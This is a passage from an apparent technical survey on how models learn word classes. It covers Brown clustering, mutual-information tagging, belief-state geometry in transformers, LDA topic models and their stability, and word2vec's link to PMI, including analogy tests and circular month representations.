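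Some of the apparent errors are distinctions of meaning. The team also scored classes by whether their members fill the same gap, as "blue" and "red" do in "the … ball". On this test, Brown's classes scored higher than the output of a tagger trained on hand-labelled text. Which words fit a gap depends on meaning as well as grammar, and the hand-made tags leave meaning out. A program that puts days of the week in one class and units of measurement in another has found a real distinction in English, but a grammatical answer key labels both as nouns, so one-to-one scoring counts at least one of the two classes as a mistake.

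### Training two classifiers to agree

A later method returned to mutual information, the quantity that Brown clustering maximizes. Stratos (2018), in *Mutual Information Maximization for Simple and Accurate Part-Of-Speech Induction*, trained two classifiers together. One assigns a label to a word from the word itself and its spelling, and the other predicts that label from the two words on either side. They could agree perfectly by giving every word the same label, so the training goal also rewards variety:

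J = H(Z) − H(q, p)

H(Z) is the entropy of the labels across the corpus. The cross-entropy H(q, p) measures how badly the context classifier p predicts the labels assigned by the word classifier q. J never exceeds the mutual information between label and context, so raising J guarantees a higher minimum for that mutual information.

On the newspaper corpus with 45 labels, the method averaged 78.1 percent many-to-one accuracy over ten random starts, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Brown clustering scored 65.6 percent, and an HMM trained with plain EM scored 62.6 percent. Most of the gain came from the spelling component. The best version scored 80.1 percent with it and 65.6 percent without it, the same as Brown clustering.

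H(Z) is highest when all the labels are equally common, so this goal encourages the same evenness that hurt EM in Johnson's one-to-one scores. Stratos reports mainly many-to-one scores, which don't penalize evenness. The final labels depend only on the word, since adding its context didn't help, so this method also gives each word type a single class.

### Belief states in transformers

Researchers have since also used HMMs to generate artificial text with a known structure. Because they define the HMM themselves, they know its states and can test whether a network trained on the text represents those states.

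A reader of such text can't observe the current state but can work out how likely each one is, as in the example of "run". These probabilities are called a belief state, though the term doesn't imply that the network holds opinions. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a machine that repeats a cycle of 0, 1 and a random digit. At first, each of the three positions in the cycle has probability 1/3. After a 1, the random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. After a second 1, the fixed 0 must come next. After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the start, but it can't be the random one. The belief state therefore contains information about later digits that the next digit's probabilities don't.

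With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For one three-state process, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict that process's next symbol, then used linear regression to predict the beliefs from its activations. The predictions reproduced the fractal, even for inputs not used to fit the regression. When they fit the regression to beliefs shuffled among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point.

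In a second process, many different beliefs give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (0.31). This held only when the team combined the activations of all layers.

However, a high R² does not by itself show that a network learned to represent the beliefs during training. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), regressions on a transformer's activations recovered the beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before any training, and at least 0.998 afterwards. Even random connections preserve traces of recent symbols, which largely determine the belief. Elman's experiment lacked this comparison with an untrained network. The 2024 experiment partly addressed the problem by showing that the fractal sharpened during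 training.

Later work tested how general the result is. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in both recurrent networks and transformers. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of symbols. Tracking every combination of their states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes ten, which is about how many the trained network used.

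The classes a model learns are sometimes coarser than the theory predicts. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) examined 45 small transformers on a different task, in which the correct belief had five possible values. After the attention step, all 45 represented only three: evidence for, evidence against, and a tie.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, moved from toy networks to six open language models with up to nine billion parameters. They gave the models no extra training, only prompts of 20,000 letters from each of 40 HMMs, most of them newly designed. Regressions recovered the beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. The team also overwrote the belief in the activations at the last ten letters. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief, which did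 not happen when the team inserted a random belief. This intervention is stronger evidence than a regression because it suggests that the models use the information.

But the team had chosen HMMs that the models could predict well. For three of the four HMM families, the regressions also did surprisingly well on simpler sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one.

### From artificial sequences to ordinary text

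Strings of F, Q and V are very different from English. Any text can be described as the output of an HMM if the HMM is allowed infinitely many states, so we can infer little from that description alone about what a language model contains. Many different HMMs can also produce exactly the same text, so even perfect prediction wouldn't identify a unique set of states.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) pushed a language model's activations in one of eight directions while it wrote ordinary-looking documents, moving to a neighbouring direction on a ring about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the resulting 102 million tokens. The small transformer's activations predicted the belief state over the hidden variable with an R² of 0.49, and predicted the current direction correctly 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent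 for an ideal observer.

A second transformer was trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other direction, and it still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the first network's R² therefore came from identifying each direction by its effect on the words. Only about 0.08 came from learning which direction tends to follow which, and these transitions distinguish an HMM from a list of word classes. The first network's arrangement of the eight directions gave clearer evidence of the transitions. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true one fitted this arrangement best.

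The evidence from ordinary text is weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the nine-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 for groups of features whose combined activity fills a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs would. For five of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either test.

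One of the five groups seems to track whether a passage is in the first, second or third person. Pushing the activations towards one of its corners produced text that matched that corner's description 42 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for a random group. Another of the five had the most consistent predictive advantage but no clear meaning. Levinson could not check any of them against the correct beliefs, because nobody knows what the hidden states of ordinary English are.

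## LDA topics: words grouped by the documents they share

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) groups words that tend to occur in the same documents, even if they are far apart in the text. Its classes, called topics, usually reflect a subject such as medicine or sport, whereas Brown clusters and the states of hidden Markov models are mostly grammatical. The IBM team's wide-window classes from 1992, such as "attorney, counsel, trial", were an early version of the same idea.

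*Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (Blei, Ng and Jordan, 2003) defined a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A topic about money might give "bank" a probability of 0.02 and "violin" almost none. A document can mix several topics, so a story about a bank sponsoring an orchestra could be part money and part music. The paper used the word "topics" as an aid to intuition and made "no epistemological claims" about them beyond their use in describing word probabilities.

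### The generative story

LDA is a generative model, which means a recipe for producing documents at random. Nobody writes this way, but a program can run the recipe backwards to work out which topics would best account for a real corpus. The researcher first chooses the number of topics. The recipe is then:

1. For each topic, draw a probability for every word in the vocabulary.
2. For each document, draw a mixture of topics, such as 0.7 of topic A and 0.3 of topic B.
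3. For each word of the document, pick a topic at random according to the mixture, then pick a word at random according to that topic.

Suppose "bank" has a probability of 0.02 in topic A and 0.01 in topic B. In a document with the mixture above, there are two ways to produce it:

- topic A: 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014
- topic B: 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003

The chance that an occurrence of "bank" came from topic A is therefore 0.014 / 0.017, or 0.82. In a document with the topic proportions reversed, it falls to 0.46. LDA uses the whole document to estimate this chance, whereas a hidden Markov model would use the neighbouring words.

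The first two steps draw from Dirichlet distributions, which are probability distributions over sets of proportions that add up to 1. These are the model's two priors, meaning its assumptions before it has any data. (The basic 2003 model had only the prior on documents, and an extended version added the one on topics.) A single number usually controls each prior, α for the mixture of topics in a document and β for the mixture of words in a topic. When α is below 1, a few topics make up nearly all of most documents. When β is below 1, topics likewise tend to concentrate on a few words. Sparse autoencoders, which have a mathematical link to topic models, also favor having only a few classes active at a time.

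The priors affect how broad the topics are. Griffiths and Steyvers (2004), in *Finding scientific topics*, explain that with scientific papers, a large β should give a few topics as broad as whole disciplines, and a small β should give many topics about specific areas of research. Using a small β on 28,154 abstracts from the journal *PNAS*, they tried eight numbers of topics between 50 and 1,000 and found that 300 accounted for the text best. They note that this number depends on both priors and on which words they removed beforehand.

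### Gibbs sampling

Nobody can calculate the exact probabilities of all the possible topic assignments, because there are far too many. With 300 topics and three million words, the number of assignments is 300 to the power of three million. Griffiths and Steyvers used Gibbs sampling, which changes one assignment at a time:

1. Put every word occurrence in the corpus in a random topic.
2. Take one occurrence out of the counts and calculate a weight for each topic.
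3. Pick a new topic for it at random, in proportion to the weights, and update the counts.
4. Repeat this for every occurrence in the corpus, and go through the corpus many times, often 1,000 or more.
5. Estimate the topics and the mixtures from the counts.

For an occurrence of word w in document d, the weight of topic j is

(n(w, j) + β) / (n(j) + Wβ) × (n(d, j) + α)

Here n(w, j) is the number of other occurrences of the word currently in topic j, n(j) is the total number of word occurrences in that topic, n(d, j) is the number of the document's other words in that topic, and W is the vocabulary size. The two factors correspond to the 0.02 and the 0.7 in the "bank" example. The priors act as small imaginary counts, so a topic that has none of the document's words still has some chance of getting one.

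The starting assignments are random, so the first topics are meaningless. But if "loan" happens to be slightly more common in topic 5 than elsewhere, more occurrences of "loan" will move there. Those occurrences make topic 5 more likely for the other words in their documents, such as "bank" and "interest". The result is a compromise between using few topics in each document and few words in each topic.

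Steyvers and Griffiths, in *Probabilistic Topic Models*, tested LDA on 16 artificial documents generated from two topics. One topic gave "money", "loan" and "bank" a probability of one third each, and the other did the same for "river", "stream" and "bank". After 64 passes, the program correctly placed "bank" in both topics, with estimates of 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39 for the first topic's words and 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35 for the second's.

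### Without word order

LDA treats a document as a bag of words, so it represents "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically. This loses grammar but keeps much of the evidence about meaning. In a 300-topic model of school reading material, "play" had a high probability in topics about music, about literature and drama, and about ball games. The program assigned it to the music topic in a passage about the jazz musician Bix Beiderbecke, to the drama topic in a passage about theatre, and to the games topic in a story about children with a book of games. LDA cannot separate the noun "play" from the verb, which a hidden Markov model would do more naturally.

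Discarding word order also breaks up phrases. When Blei and colleagues applied a 100-topic model to a news story, it divided the name "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" among several topics. The topics themselves, from 16,000 Associated Press articles, weren't always clean either. The team named one of them "Education" because its leading words were "school", "students" and "schools". But its top 15 also included "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti", the names of two Haitian presidents and their country. The topic had probably absorbed an unrelated news story, which the name hides. (Later researchers tested whether topics make sense by asking people to spot an intruding word.)

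LDA puts very common words such as "the" and "of" in nearly every topic because they occur in every document, so researchers usually delete them beforehand using a hand-made list.

### Joining LDA to a hidden Markov model

In *Integrating Topics and Syntax*, Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues (2005) built a model that learns to separate common words from content words. A hidden Markov model moves from state to state, and most states produce words from their own fixed lists. One state instead gets its word from LDA, using the document's mixture of topics. The hidden Markov model therefore determines when a content word comes next, and LDA supplies the word.

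The program learns without labels which words to assign to ordinary states and which to topics. A state with fixed probabilities can predict "the" well because the word is about equally common in every document. "Blood" is common in some documents and absent from most, so a topic predicts it better. Short-range patterns that stay the same across documents therefore end up in the ordinary states, and long-range patterns that vary between documents in the topics.

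The team trained the model on about 13 million words, with 200 topics and 20 states, and compared it with LDA alone. They left the common words in.

| Model | Leading words of some classes |
|---|---|
| LDA alone | the, blood, of, body, heart |
| Joint model, topics | blood, heart, pressure, body, lungs |
| | forest, trees, forests, land, soil |
| Joint model, states | in, for, to, on, with |
| | he, you, they, I, she |
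| | said, made, used, came, went |

The joint model assigned both of the team's corpora a higher probability than LDA or a hidden Markov model alone did, but it was no better at some practical tasks. When the team used the topics to sort 500 documents into 15 genres, LDA alone was right 51 to 54 percent of the time and the joint model 41 to 48 percent, although the margins of error were wide. The joint model assigned only about 20 percent of the words to topics, which left less evidence about each document's subject.

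The split between function words and content words also depended on the corpus. In 1,713 papers from NIPS, a machine learning conference, the model assigned "model", "algorithm" and "network" to the ordinary states, alongside words with little subject matter. These words appear in nearly every paper in that field, so they do little to distinguish one paper from another. In a general corpus they would probably count as content words. The model had separated words that vary between documents from words that don't, which only partly matches the grammatical distinction.

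The model could still class occurrences of the same word differently. It treated "graph" as a function word in a sentence about "the left graph", meaning a figure, and as a content word in a paper on graph theory.

### When topics are unique

Even with unlimited text, the word frequencies may not determine the topics. Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, "goal" and "vote", and "goal" makes up between 35 and 65 percent of every document. One explanation is a sports topic that produces "goal" 80 percent of the time and a politics topic that produces it 20 percent of the time. Another is a sports topic that always produces "goal" and a politics topic that never does. Both fit every document exactly. A document in which 65 percent of the words are "goal" is 75 percent sports under the first explanation and 65 percent sports under the second.

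Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, showed that the ambiguity disappears if each topic has an anchor word, a word with reasonable probability in that topic and zero probability in every other. Their example is "soccer" for a sports topic. The word doesn't have to appear in every document about sports, but any document that contains it must be at least partly about sports. In the two-word example, only the second explanation gives each topic an anchor word.

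Anchor words also make the topics easier to find. The method counts how often words occur together in documents. The pattern of co-occurrence for "soccer" reflects only the sports topic, while the pattern for a word like "play" is a weighted average of the patterns for several anchor words. If you plot each word by its pattern, the anchor words are at the corners and all the other words lie between them. A program can find the corners first and then work out how each remaining word divides among the topics.

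This takes a manageable amount of computation, unlike the more obvious approach of finding the topics that give the text the highest probability. That problem is NP-hard even with two topics, according to *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees* (2012), so no known method can solve it efficiently in every case.

The guarantee assumes that a topic model generated the documents, which isn't true of real documents. It can also require a lot of text. In the main term of Arora and colleagues' formula, either halving the probability of the anchor words or doubling the number of topics multiplies the number of documents needed by 64. Their evidence that anchor words are common in practice comes from topics that other programs had already fitted, so it could partly reflect those programs' tendency to produce concentrated topics. There are weaker conditions, such as subset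 separability, which *Sparse topic modeling via spectral decomposition and thresholding* (2023) mentions.

### How much topics change between runs

Ordinary LDA programs don't look for anchor words, and their results vary from run to run. *Improving Reliability of Latent Dirichlet Allocation by Assessing Its Stability* (2020) traces the variation to the random initial assignments and the random choices during sampling. The numbering of topics is also arbitrary, so topic 12 in one run may correspond to topic 87 in another. To compare runs, researchers first have to pair up the most similar topics.

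Steyvers and Griffiths did this for two runs with 100 topics each and found that many topics had close matches. In the worst-matched pair, both topics were about money, but one began "money, gold, poor, found, rich" and the other "money, pay, bank, income, interest". Depending on which run they saw, a reader might conclude that the corpus discusses either wealth and poverty or personal finance.

Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017), in *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, measured the problem on a larger scale. They ran LDA 100 times on each of ten corpora, changing only the seed, and set the number of topics to the number of human-assigned categories. They compared the ten leading words of each matched pair of topics, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two lists combined. The average score ranged from 0.86 for BBC news to 0.53, or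 about seven shared words out of ten, for *New York Times* articles from 2003.

The *Times* corpus had only seven topics, so an excess of topics is unlikely to explain the low score. When the team assigned each document to its main topic, none of the 4,950 pairs of runs agreed completely. A topic's label can be more stable than its list of words. The sports topic appeared in all five of the runs the team printed, but its leading words included "giants" and "jets" in one run and "yankees" and "mets" in another.

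Some topics are much more stable than others. Mantyla, Claes and Farooq (2018), in *Measuring LDA Topic Stability from Clusters of Replicated Runs*, ran LDA 20 times, with 20 topics each time, on 271,236 notes that programmers had written about changes to the Firefox web browser. They sorted the resulting 400 topics into 20 clusters and scored how well the word lists in each cluster agreed, with 1 for identical lists. The best cluster scored 0.95. Its topics began "backed, changeset, tree, closed, backout" and concerned the reversal of earlier changes. The worst scored 0.34 and contained words such as "update", "add" and "support", which could appear in almost any such note. (The clustering didn't require one topic from each run, so a low score could also mean that a cluster had combined different topics.)

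### Remedies, and what they can't fix

Mantyla and colleagues suggest reporting a stability score beside each topic. Readers can use the score to see which topics to distrust, though it doesn't make any topic more stable.

Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, combined ten runs by grouping similar topics and averaging each group. In 97 percent of their comparisons, the combined topics matched human labels for the documents better than the median single run did.

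Topics from newer models also varied between runs. Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with four neural topic models, running each ten times with randomly chosen settings. On a scale where 0 means identical word rankings, the average distance between runs was 0.22 to 0.41 for LDA and 0.38 to 0.84 for the neural models. Fixing the settings narrowed the gap, but LDA remained more stable in most cases. Of 35 recent papers that proposed neural topic models, none had compared topic stability.

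Belford and colleagues got the largest improvement, but with non-negative matrix factorization rather than LDA. This method splits the table of word counts into topics and mixtures without modeling how the documents were generated. On posts from 20 internet newsgroups, it scored 0.66 with random starting values, about the same as LDA. Calculating the starting values from the data raised the score to 0.81. The score reached 0.93 when they also fitted 100 models, each with a tenth of the documents left out, and combined the results. On most of the other corpora, this last procedure gave the same leading words every time.

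However, a program can easily achieve perfect stability by always starting from the same arbitrary values, even if its topics are bad. Belford and colleagues call this "redundant stability". They therefore also checked their topics against human categories.

A stricter test needs a corpus whose topics are known. In *Repeatability is not recovery*, Magsarjav, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) used LDA's generative process to create 50 artificial corpora from each of five sets of ten topics, then fitted LDA to each corpus 50 times. When they compared the full lists of word probabilities, the fitted topics resembled one another more than they resembled the true topics, for all five sets. Some of this gap is unavoidable because all 50 fits to a corpus used the same 1,000 documents. Any chance pattern in those documents would have shifted every fit in the same direction, and refitting with more seeds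 would not have revealed it.

The team reports one exception, in which LDA recovered the ten leading words of each topic almost perfectly. In that case no two topics shared any words, so every word was an anchor word. The result is hard to interpret because each topic gave equal probability to 100 words. The true topics therefore had no leading ten, and the score must depend partly on how the program broke ties.

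## Word embeddings: analogies, circles and the counts behind them

A word embedding represents each word type as a vector, usually of a few hundred numbers, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. An embedding has no list of classes, so researchers look for regions, such as one that contains the names of animals, and for directions, such as one that leads from "man" to "woman" and also, roughly, from "king" to "queen". Sparse coding, a forerunner of sparse autoencoders, finds directions by building each vector from a few entries of a large dictionary. "Bank" has a single vector for all its uses, just as it has a single Brown cluster, but the vector can lie fairly close both to words about money and to words about rivers.

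Embeddings also rely on the same kind of evidence as Brown clustering, which is how much more often words occur together than chance predicts.

### Real pairs and random pairs

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released the program word2vec in 2013, and it made embeddings popular. Its best-known method, skip-gram with negative sampling, trains the vectors to separate real pairs of nearby words from random pairs:

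1. Give every word type two vectors of random numbers, one for when it is the word in question and one for when it is the context, meaning a neighbour of some other word.
2. Go through the corpus, pairing each word w with each neighbour c that is within a few positions of it.
3. Multiply the word vector of w by the context vector of c, number by number, and add up the results. This sum is the dot product w · c. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns it into a probability that the pair is real.
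4. Adjust both vectors slightly to raise that probability.
5. Draw k random words, choosing frequent words more often, and pair each with w. Adjust the vectors to lower the probability that these pairs are real.

Researchers usually keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors. "Thursday" and "Friday" should end up close together because they appear near the same words, and training pulls both towards those words' context vectors.

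Nothing in this recipe mentions mutual information. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), found it there by asking which dot product would be best for each pair. Suppose a pair occurs A times in the corpus, and the random draws produce it B times on average. With x for the dot product, the pair contributes this much to the training goal:

A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x)

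The contribution is highest where its slope is zero, which is where A σ(−x) = B σ(x). Since σ(x) / σ(−x) equals e^x, the best dot product is log(A / B). B is k times the number of occurrences that chance predicts, so

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

For example, suppose a pair would occur twice by chance but occurs 16 times. Its PMI is log 8, or 2.08 using natural logarithms. With k = 5, the random draws produce the pair ten times, and the best dot product is log(16/10) = 0.47. The function σ turns this into a probability of 16/26, or 0.62, the share of the pair's 26 occurrences that are real.

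The PMI values can be arranged in a large table with a row for every word and a column for every context. Training adjusts two much smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, so that their product reproduces the large table with the constant log k subtracted from each cell. This is called implicit matrix factorization because the program never builds the large table.

The formula is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its own best value. Levy and Goldberg had a vocabulary of 189,533 words, so their table had about 36 billion cells. Their vectors had at most 1,000 numbers each and could only approximate most cells. Word2vec's training goal puts more weight on getting the frequent pairs right.

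A closer fit to the table doesn't necessarily make a better embedding. Levy and Goldberg also represented each word by its row of the table, with negative values set to zero (some repair is necessary because a pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity). With k = 1, the rows came within 0.0001 percent of the best possible value of the training goal, while word2vec's 1,000-number vectors were 7.4 percent short of it. Yet on grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", word2vec's best score was 63 percent and the rows' best was 47 percent. The rows did slightly better on a mixed set of analogies, and the two were about equal at matching human ratings of word similarity. Levy and Goldberg suspect that word2vec's emphasis on frequent pairs helps with grammar, which depends on very common neighbours such as "the" and "had".

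### How subtraction can find a queen

The best-known property of embeddings is that if you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen". PMI offers a simple explanation. Suppose that being royal adds a fixed amount to a word's PMI with each context, and being female adds another fixed amount. Here are some invented values:

| Context | man | woman | king | queen |
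|---|---|---|---|---|
| throne | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| dress | −1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| she | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Being royal adds 5, 1 and −1 in the three rows, and being female adds 0, 3 and 2. In every row, king − man + woman equals queen. For "dress", that is 0 − (−1) + 2 = 3.

The same equation then holds for the vectors. The vector king − man + woman − queen has a dot product of zero with every context vector, because the PMI values cancel and so do the four copies of log k. If the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector has this property, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly.

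PMI is a logarithm, so adding to it multiplies the co-occurrence rate. The assumption is therefore that royalty makes a word, say, 30 times as likely to appear near "throne", whether the word refers to a man or a woman. That sounds plausible, but most earlier explanations of analogies simply assumed it.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive it from a model of how often words occur together. In the model, each word is a list of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal, and feminine or masculine. Each attribute independently multiplies the rate at which two words occur together. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s if the words match on the attribute and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength. If royalty has a strength of 0.5 and gender 0.2, "king" and "queen" occur together 1.5 × 0.8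 = 1.2 times as often as by chance, and "king" and "woman" 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 times as often. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, which gives the fixed additions in the table.

The model also shows which attributes an embedding captures first. A matrix like the PMI table is a sum of patterns called eigenvectors. Each pattern has one number per word, and multiplying it by the matrix only rescales it. The scaling factor, called the eigenvalue, measures the pattern's strength. An embedding with ten dimensions keeps only the ten strongest patterns. In the simplest version of the model, one pattern has the same value for every word, and each of the others corresponds to one attribute. The gender pattern, for example, is +1 for every feminine word and −1 for every masculine one.

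If royalty is stronger than gender, a two-dimensional embedding contains only the constant and royalty. "King" and "queen" are then at the same point, so they tie as answers to the analogy. A third dimension adds gender and separates them.

Factorizing the raw ratios instead of their logarithms adds dimensions for combinations of attributes, such as royalty times gender. The royalty-times-gender dimension is +1 for "man" and "queen" and −1 for "woman" and "king". In it, king − man + woman comes to −3 while queen is +1, so the analogy fails. Korchinski and colleagues found that logarithms also gave more accurate analogies than raw ratios on Wikipedia text.

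The model assumes that a word exists for every combination of attributes, which isn't true of any language. But analogies still worked well with 12 or more dimensions in a simulation that had 12 attributes, kept a random 15 percent of the words and added noise to the counts. Using far too many dimensions made the results worse in noisy simulations, because the extra ones held only noise. Another version of the model allows a neutral value, as for the gender of "table". Words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy are harder to include.

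### Analogies without their examples

In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) tested whether an embedding learns a relation, such as the one between countries and capitals, from sentences that mention both words in a pair. For one relation at a time, they removed every sentence that contained one of its example pairs, such as "Lisbon" and "Portugal", and trained word2vec again from scratch, using the method that predicts a word from its neighbours.

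Average accuracy across six relations fell only from 51.9 to 43.7 percent. It was 41.2 percent in a harsher test that removed every sentence containing any two words from the relation's list, so that even "Lisbon" and "Spain" never appeared in the same sentence.

The model of attributes explains why so much survives. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 cells in the table. Just 128 pairs of words differ only in gender, and they occupy 256 cells because each pair appears in both orders. Blanking these cells leaves more than 99 percent of the table intact. The gender of "king" still shows in its counts with "he", "duke", "actress" and every other gendered word. As the number of attributes grows, the affected share of the table shrinks towards zero, and so does the effect on the gender pattern.

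Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia by setting the relevant cells to zero, and accuracy barely fell. Deleting real sentences is a tougher test, and the results varied more. Accuracy on family relations, such as king and queen, fell from 91.1 to 85.0 percent, but accuracy on a long list of world capitals fell from 49.4 to 31.3 percent. This is probably because thousands of words share the attribute of gender, whereas the link between Muscat and Oman depends much more on sentences that mention both.

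### What an analogy test measures

These percentages come from Mikolov and colleagues' standard test set, which has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, such as capitals, currencies and plurals. Given "debug is to debugging as scream is to what", the program computes debugging − debug + scream and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. The program can't return any of the three words in the question, which makes the test easier.

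Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed the rule that excludes the question's own words as answers. The nearest word was then the third word of the question in 93 percent of cases, so the nearest word to king − man + woman is usually "king".

With the rule in place, the program can often find the right answer without using the relation. Linzen returned the nearest neighbour of the third word and got 70 percent of the plurals right, because the nearest word to "banana" is often "bananas". Even reversing the relation, by adding the first word and subtracting the second, got 45 percent of the plurals right.

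Linzen also reversed the questions. If a relation is a fixed direction, it should work equally well backwards, but accuracy fell by 11 points on average. For US cities and their states, it fell from 69 to 17 percent, which is understandable because many cities share a state and a single direction can't lead from Illinois to all of its cities. But accuracy also fell for common capitals, from 90 to 53 percent, even though each country has only one.

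However, the full method beat every shortcut in every category. Its margin depended on how many surrounding words were used in training. With a window of two words on each side, the full method scored 53 percent and the nearest-neighbour shortcut 11 percent. With ten words on each side, they scored 58 and 25 percent. The narrow window therefore gave better evidence of consistent directions despite its lower score, because its margin over the shortcut was larger. It was also better at verb endings, while the wide window was better at matching cities with states, in line with the IBM team's 1992 results.

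In *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (2017), Rogers, Drozd and Li found the same dependence on similarity between words in the standard method and in two better-performing ones. They argued against treating such arrows as a model of linguistic relations.

The rule that excludes words in the question from the possible answers has also misled people about bias. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, examined notorious results such as "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". An unbiased embedding should answer "computer programmer", but the rule excludes that answer. Without the rule, the answer was "computer programmer", and the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what" changed from "nurse" to "doctor". Removing the rule also cut accuracy on the standard test set from 74 to 21 percent.

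Choosing which answers to report can also mislead. Nissim and colleagues describe researchers who accidentally asked the reverse of the questions they intended, and still found answers lower down the list that seemed to confirm the bias they were looking for. Nissim and colleagues are clear that embeddings are biased, but they object to using analogies to measure that bias.

In Korchinski and colleagues' ideal model, king − man + woman = queen holds exactly, and no answers need to be banned. Real embeddings need the ban, so the equation can only be approximate in them. The arrow from "man" to "woman" points in roughly the right direction but doesn't take you far enough from "king".

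A fairer test checks whether the arrows between correct pairs are closer to parallel than the arrows between mismatched pairs. If countries occupy one region and capitals another, the arrow from any country to any capital points in about the same direction, and the one from France to Tokyo is nearly parallel to the one from Japan to Paris. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) separates this regional effect from consistency between correct pairs. It finds that the effect may explain part of the success of embeddings on analogies, but that several standard embeddings show consistent pairing on a newer and broader set of relations. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the arrows with people's judgements of which relations are similar and found a closer match for some kinds of relation than for others.

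### Months in a circle

The months form a cycle, with December next to January and opposite June, so yes-or-no attributes don't suit them. Researchers had noticed that large language models represent the months as points around a circle and historical years as points along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that word embeddings have the same shapes, and derive these shapes from counts of word pairs.

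They start from a table that is close to PMI but easier to work with:

M(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)))

P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i)P(j) is how often they would by chance. The value is 0 for a pair at chance level, 1 for a pair three times as common as chance (where PMI is log 3, or about 1.1), and −2 for a pair that never occurs (where PMI is minus infinity). Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec approximately learns this table's strongest patterns. A word's coordinate in each dimension is its entry in the corresponding pattern times the square root of the absolute value of that pattern's eigenvalue.

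Karkada and colleagues built the table from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They counted neighbours up to 16 words away, giving more weight to closer ones. For pairs of months, the values depend almost entirely on the interval between the two, which wraps around the end of the year. April and June, for example, are about as strongly associated as September and November. Karkada and colleagues call this property translation symmetry, because moving both months along the calendar by the same amount barely changes their association. The association fades roughly exponentially as the interval grows, though a month's association with itself doesn't fit the curve.

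The symmetry is enough to produce a circle. Four seasons show how, with made-up values of 1.5 for a season with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

1. Each row is the row above moved one place to the right. This is the symmetry.
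2. Take a wave that rises and falls once a year: 1 for winter, 0 for spring, −1 for summer and 0 for autumn. To multiply it by the table, multiply each row by the wave, entry by entry, and add up. Winter's row gives 1.5. Spring's gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, summer's gives −1.5 and autumn's gives 0.
3. The result is the same wave, 1.5 times as large. So the wave is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is 1.5.
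4. The same wave one season later, 0, 1, 0, −1, must have the same eigenvalue, since the table looks the same from every season.
5. Use the two waves as coordinates. Winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). These points lie on a circle, in the right order.
6. A faster wave, 1, −1, 1, −1, is also an eigenvector, but its eigenvalue is only 0.5. It adds a weaker ripple in a third dimension.

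There is also a constant pattern, but it gives every season the same coordinate, so it moves the circle without changing its shape.

With 12 months the waves are cosines and sines. The reason they survive multiplication is that the months n places before and n places after a given month have equal weight, and

cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos(a) cos(b)

Each such pair of months therefore contributes a multiple of the wave's value at the month halfway between them. This is the basis of Fourier analysis, which breaks any repeating pattern into waves of different frequencies.

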